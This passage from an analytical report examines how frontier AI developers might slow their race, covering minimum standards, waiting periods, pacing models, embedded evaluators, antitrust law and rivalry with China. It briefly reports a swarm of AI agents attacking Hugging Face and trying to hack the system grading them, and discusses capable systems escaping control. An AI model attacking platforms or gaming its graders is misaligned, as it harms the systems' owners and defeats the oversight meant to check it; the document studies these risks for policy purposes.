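The clause survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring. A comparison by the campaign group Not For Private Gain shows that it would have lapsed by default under an earlier plan, but the later plan kept it with the rest of the charter. How much it matters now is less clear. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could support a joint pause, but it includes no trigger and no commitment to stop competing.

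A party that helps a rival before agreeing on its own share has little to bargain with later. In 1943, Britain merged its work on the atomic bomb into the larger American project, which was ahead, and left the American president to decide the terms of any later commercial use. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut off most of the cooperation, so Britain built its own bomb.

### Minimum standards

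A government can forbid the first release until the product meets a quality standard, which works better than any other rule in Qi's model. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, the race leads to a release after 0.38 units of time, when the system has reached about a third of its possible quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when the system has reached 93%, and a standard set at that level prevents any earlier release. A tax equal to the harm from each release delays it only to 0.78 and closes 54% of the welfare gap, because being first is still profitable.

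These numbers depend on Qi's assumption that systems become safer as they improve, which suits many products better than advanced AI. In Gan's model, a more capable system is more likely to escape control, and safety comes from a separate stock of knowledge. A standard for such systems has to test safety itself, because a very capable and very dangerous model could pass a quality test.

A standard can also cause a collision when entry is expensive. If the law in the entry example forbids entry below a demand of 8, both firms may enter at the same time, just as they may with a plain promise to wait. The regulator would have to decide who goes first as well as when. It could draw lots, but when American regulators did this for mobile-phone licences in the 1980s, they attracted many applicants who did not intend to run a network and hoped to sell any licence they won.

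Qi pointed to the European Union's AI Act as the broadest standard of this kind, but noted that the technical standards that should define compliance have come late and that a company can release its model elsewhere first. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with safety requirements, and the law that replaced it a year later requires disclosure rather than tests of quality.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for the whole industry. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate at successive capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but they proposed no way to enforce them. One measure of capability they favoured is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's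 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that this is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from letting a model reason before it answers. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold based on this measure while its system became more capable.

### Mandatory waiting periods

Qi claimed that a mandatory waiting period backfires, although it seems simpler than a standard because a regulator only has to track dates. Under this rule, a company must announce that its model is ready, stop work on it and wait for a fixed time before release. Companies then race to announce first. Qi concluded that they would announce earlier by the full length of the delay, so the public would get a worse model on the same date as before.

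The paper is an early draft without peer review. Qi is right that the companies would race to announce, but the paper's own profit formula does not support the conclusion that the delay would make them announce sooner. A delay that applies to everyone reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same percentage, so the point at which they are equal doesn't move. Companies should therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public would get the same model later.

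The result is similar in the entry example. If a firm must pay its 100 and then wait a year for its first profits, the delay has the same effect as a 4% rise in the entry cost, so the first firm commits at a demand of 5.55 instead of 5.33. But if announcing is free and not binding, both firms can announce years ahead, and the waiting period will be over before demand reaches 5.33. American power plant developers did something like this for years, holding places in the queue by requesting grid connections for projects they might never build. In 2023, federal regulators responded by requiring larger deposits and charging penalties for withdrawal.

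Whether a waiting period makes a product safer depends mainly on what happens during it. Qi accepted that a delay would improve quality if the company could keep working on the model, and that a review might help by screening out bad models. An announcement also gives rivals notice, which can help firms wait together.

One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The company that finished its model first could still start using it for this first, so companies would still have a reason to finish early, but each round of improvement would take longer. If a new generation took six months and relied heavily on the one before, a 75-day wait would lengthen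 the cycle by about two fifths.

The wait could also narrow the gap between leading and following if the company released the model during it, since rivals could learn from the model before the company had used it for research. The company could avoid that by keeping the model private. It could also get around the wait by using a series of slightly improved models, each too small a step to count as new, so the law would have to define a new model as carefully as it defines the length of the wait.

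## Applying such commitments to frontier AI: monitoring, trust and antitrust law

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Within three months, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a plan, his main competitors had praised it and six companies had signed an accord at the White House, but none of this committed any company to a common limit on speed.

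### What the companies proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He believed researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

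His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

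Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* did not count this as a full endorsement because he named no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

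On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan described its four layers: controls that monitor a company's models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

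In November, Amodei outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and pacing in general. He wanted states to be free to go further, and developers to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law.

### When two developers would slow down without a contract

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped had to stop for good. In the new model, two firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

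Fudenberg and Koh compared two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always goes at full speed. When two pacing firms are level, they both advance exactly as fast as safety research. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it normally holds back while the other goes at full speed to catch up, so the leader has to give up its lead.

Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 50% and lowers its rival's by 40%, safety research moves at half that speed, and the discount rate is 15%. When both firms keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 5% a year without risk. When both race, profits grow by 10% a year until the disaster. The table gives each firm's value as a multiple of its current annual profit, assuming the risk doesn't depend on how far the firms are ahead of safety research.

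| Yearly risk once ahead of safety | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | Either |
| 30% | 10 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

The first boundary is a risk of 5% a year. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so the firms gain by accepting the danger below that level. The second boundary is 25%. A firm that is ahead and slows to the pace of safety research gives up 25 percentage points of growth in its own profits but avoids the danger while it remains ahead. Above 25%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

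Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both prefer pacing, as both preferred waiting in the upgrade example, but neither can achieve it alone.

These ranges imply that making it safer to run ahead can start a race. If engineers cut the risk of running ahead from 15% a year to 3%, two firms that had been pacing would start to race. The firms would be better off, but a disaster that pacing had prevented would now be certain to happen eventually, after 33 years on average, and the public would bear losses that the firms ignore. Faster safety research, by contrast, favors pacing. If it moved at 80% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries of the ranges would fall to 2% and 10%, and at a risk of 15% only pacing would be an equilibrium.

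Pacing can also come too late. At a risk of 15%, two evenly matched firms would rather keep racing than wait if safety research needed more than about 4.6 years to catch up with them. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. If so, voluntary restraint is less likely, at least with these numbers.

The model assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on it. But one developer may believe the risk is 3% a year while another believes it is 30%, and the first would then race regardless of what the second did.

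### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that see a rival's progress only after a fixed delay. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to, and races for ever once it discovers a breach. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival cannot take that lead away.

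At a risk of 15% a year, a firm whose breach was detected at once would be worth five years of current profit, the same as in a race. Each year the breach goes undetected adds another year of profit. Pacing is worth ten years of profit, so it survives a detection delay of up to five years. The longest delay it can survive falls to 2.4 years at a risk of 10%, about a year at 7%, and six months at 6%.

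So if rivals can hide their progress for a few months, the delay matters mainly when the risk is close to the level at which they would race anyway. Faster progress would shorten the tolerable delays, to a quarter of their length if every rate in the example were four times as high. Better monitoring can't help if the risk is below the first boundary, because the firms would rather race even if they saw everything.

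Musk's suggestion that companies withhold new capabilities from the public while research continues would lengthen the delay. It might protect the public from misuse, but rivals would see less of what each company had achieved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay or remove it. Under Amodei's proposal, as Infobae described it, they would have desks, badges and company computers and could talk to employees directly. They would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

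By December, practice seemed to have fallen short of this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised developers for letting evaluators in but wrote that evaluators weren't getting the full access an employee has, partly because developers had trade secrets to protect. This problem may be easier to solve for pacing than it looks, because rivals need to know only how fast a company is moving, and an evaluator could report that without revealing the company's methods. The report would have to reach rivals quickly, however, and cover training runs and internal use as well as finished models.

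Rivals would also have to believe the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic had family and funding ties to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. A competitor would have to consider that an evaluator with $1 billion at stake has a reason not to upset its client, although these ties do not prove that either evaluator would hide a breach.

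Even a perfect evaluator can report only what a company has done. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms could also keep racing because each suspected that its rival would never stop, and inspecting a rival's current training runs cannot show whether that suspicion is correct.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan tried to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

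Gan measured total danger as cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 for a 75% chance of catastrophe and 0.06 for a 6% chance. The main question is how much a month's delay must lower this figure before a laboratory will accept the delay.

Under a common rule, the only cost of a month's delay is that profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that costs 0.25% of their value, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds another 0.075, for a total of 0.0825. A racing laboratory therefore accepts a month's delay only if the benefit is at least 33 times what a common rule would require.

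| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Taking speed out of the contest for the prize achieves 91% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. But if each laboratory already counted all the hazard it added, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so neither percentage alone measures the contest's importance. Gan averages the two percentages to get 65%.

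If one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A rule that delayed everyone by at most a year would lower the chance to 47%. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, the pace would be the same as under the common rule, for the reasons given in the previous section.

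In this model, the Accord would reduce the danger without slowing the race. If its audits led every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the laboratories would also raise the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

### How far to trust the calibration

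The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set the importance of a head start to the value that produces this result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that the real contest is that strong.

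When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share of the gap between racing and a common rule fell from 65% to 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, the contest can't explain the assumed pace at all, because the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even without a prize to race for. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher's estimate is 5% to 10%. The researchers were answering a broader question, so their estimates don't refute the calibration, but its main result does depend on a pessimistic view of the danger.

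The calibration also fails if the period takes less than about 13 months at full speed, because no contest then makes laboratories settle on a 50% share. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start, the laboratories instead spend everything they can on capabilities.

The 69 months are not a recommendation for society either, because the model leaves out the benefits customers get from better AI and the harm a catastrophe does outside the three companies. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who agrees would count a month's delay as a much larger loss than 0.25%, though they might also count a catastrophe as a larger loss.

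Gan concluded that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can keep to a slower pace without any contract. They disagree mainly because in Gan's model each laboratory chooses a single research share for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if a rival does. Gan accepted that letting the laboratories respond to each other could change the result. Whether a pledge between real developers would hold therefore depends on how soon they could detect a breach, and on whether speeding up in response would still hurt the company that broke the pledge.

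### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States, even if their reasons are good. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including those that fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

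A promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight thought that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement whose only purpose was to slow development. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. People harmed by an illegal agreement can also sue for three times their losses, so companies risk lawsuits from customers as well as the government.

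Gan's model gives some reason to treat pacing differently from an ordinary restriction on output. Under the common rule, the share of computing power available to customers rises from 45% to about 95%. Customers would get more AI services but wait longer for better models. Gan noted that the model has no prices, so it cannot show that customers would gain or that an exemption would be harmless.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight called this protection partial, and said that companies that jointly fund safety research while setting their own timetables are in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down together. But the models suggest that agreeing to slow down together does more to stop a race.

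Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, companies could still face private lawsuits, so a secure exemption would probably have to come from Congress. The political prospects looked poor. Alberto reported that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Some forms of restraint need no antitrust exemption. Any company may decide on its own to slow down or admit evaluators, as Anthropic did. Competitors may also jointly ask the government to regulate them all, and a legal limit on the pace of development is not an agreement between companies.

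Joint waiting is generally lawful too. American courts do not treat similar behaviour as an agreement when each company only responds to what it sees its rivals do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves this way. The legal risk comes when firms try to align their expectations, which is what those between the two boundaries most need to do. A public offer to slow down if others do the same could become evidence of an agreement, so it is legally riskier than an unconditional announcement of a slowdown. Gan noted that even the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards.

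### Would pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

The American Conservative argued that pacing would create an AI cartel. Established companies can afford to comply with expensive rules that would cripple a newcomer, and open models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, could suffer most.

The option-game models support part of this complaint. Firms that wait together earn more than firms that race, so a cartel would also want to wait. In the example with a 15% risk, pacing doubles each firm's value. Amodei's proposal could therefore come from a company that cared only about profit or from one that cared only about safety, so his motives are hard to infer from it.

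Who gains depends on the type of rule. Audits and embedded evaluators cost much the same whether a company is large or small, so they burden newcomers most. A speed limit that applies only to the most advanced models disadvantages the leaders, because it slows them while everyone else catches up. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is ahead loses its whole lead. A government worried about incumbents could exempt less capable models from both kinds of rule, but it would then need a reliable way to tell when a newcomer had reached the frontier.

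Competition and safety conflict here, and better drafting can't remove the conflict. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. If the model is right, the concentrated industry that critics fear would also be safer. But that would be a poor reason to protect incumbents if a common rule could cut the risk to 6% without excluding anyone.

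### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement between American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors, who are about seven months behind on average. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would be gone after 14 months, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by only seven months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Such an agreement could not provide that much without letting the Chinese companies overtake, unless the lead grew or they slowed down too.

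They might slow down somewhat without being asked, because they would have less to copy. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to prevent models from being stolen or copied without authorisation through their answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would give American companies more time to go slowly.

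They would also make the third step of his plan harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reported. A government that believes this has little reason to join an agreement that would keep it in second place. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, by contrast, the leader lets the follower catch up, which gives both the same interest in going slowly from then on. Few American politicians would accept letting China catch up.

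Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi replied that this is an objection to pausing alone, and wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The difference between acting alone and acting together also matters for slowing development. A developer that expects China to race whatever happens should wait no longer than its lead allows, but one that thinks China might reciprocate has a reason to find out whether it would.

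Verification would be much harder between countries than between companies. For the third step, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself and compared it with the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was barely possible. Each side could check the missile limits by using satellites to count silos and submarines. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training the next model. To find out, a government would need inspectors on site or trustworthy monitoring devices on the chips, and the other side would have to agree to either.

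By November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other about an accident, but it would not reveal a secret training run.
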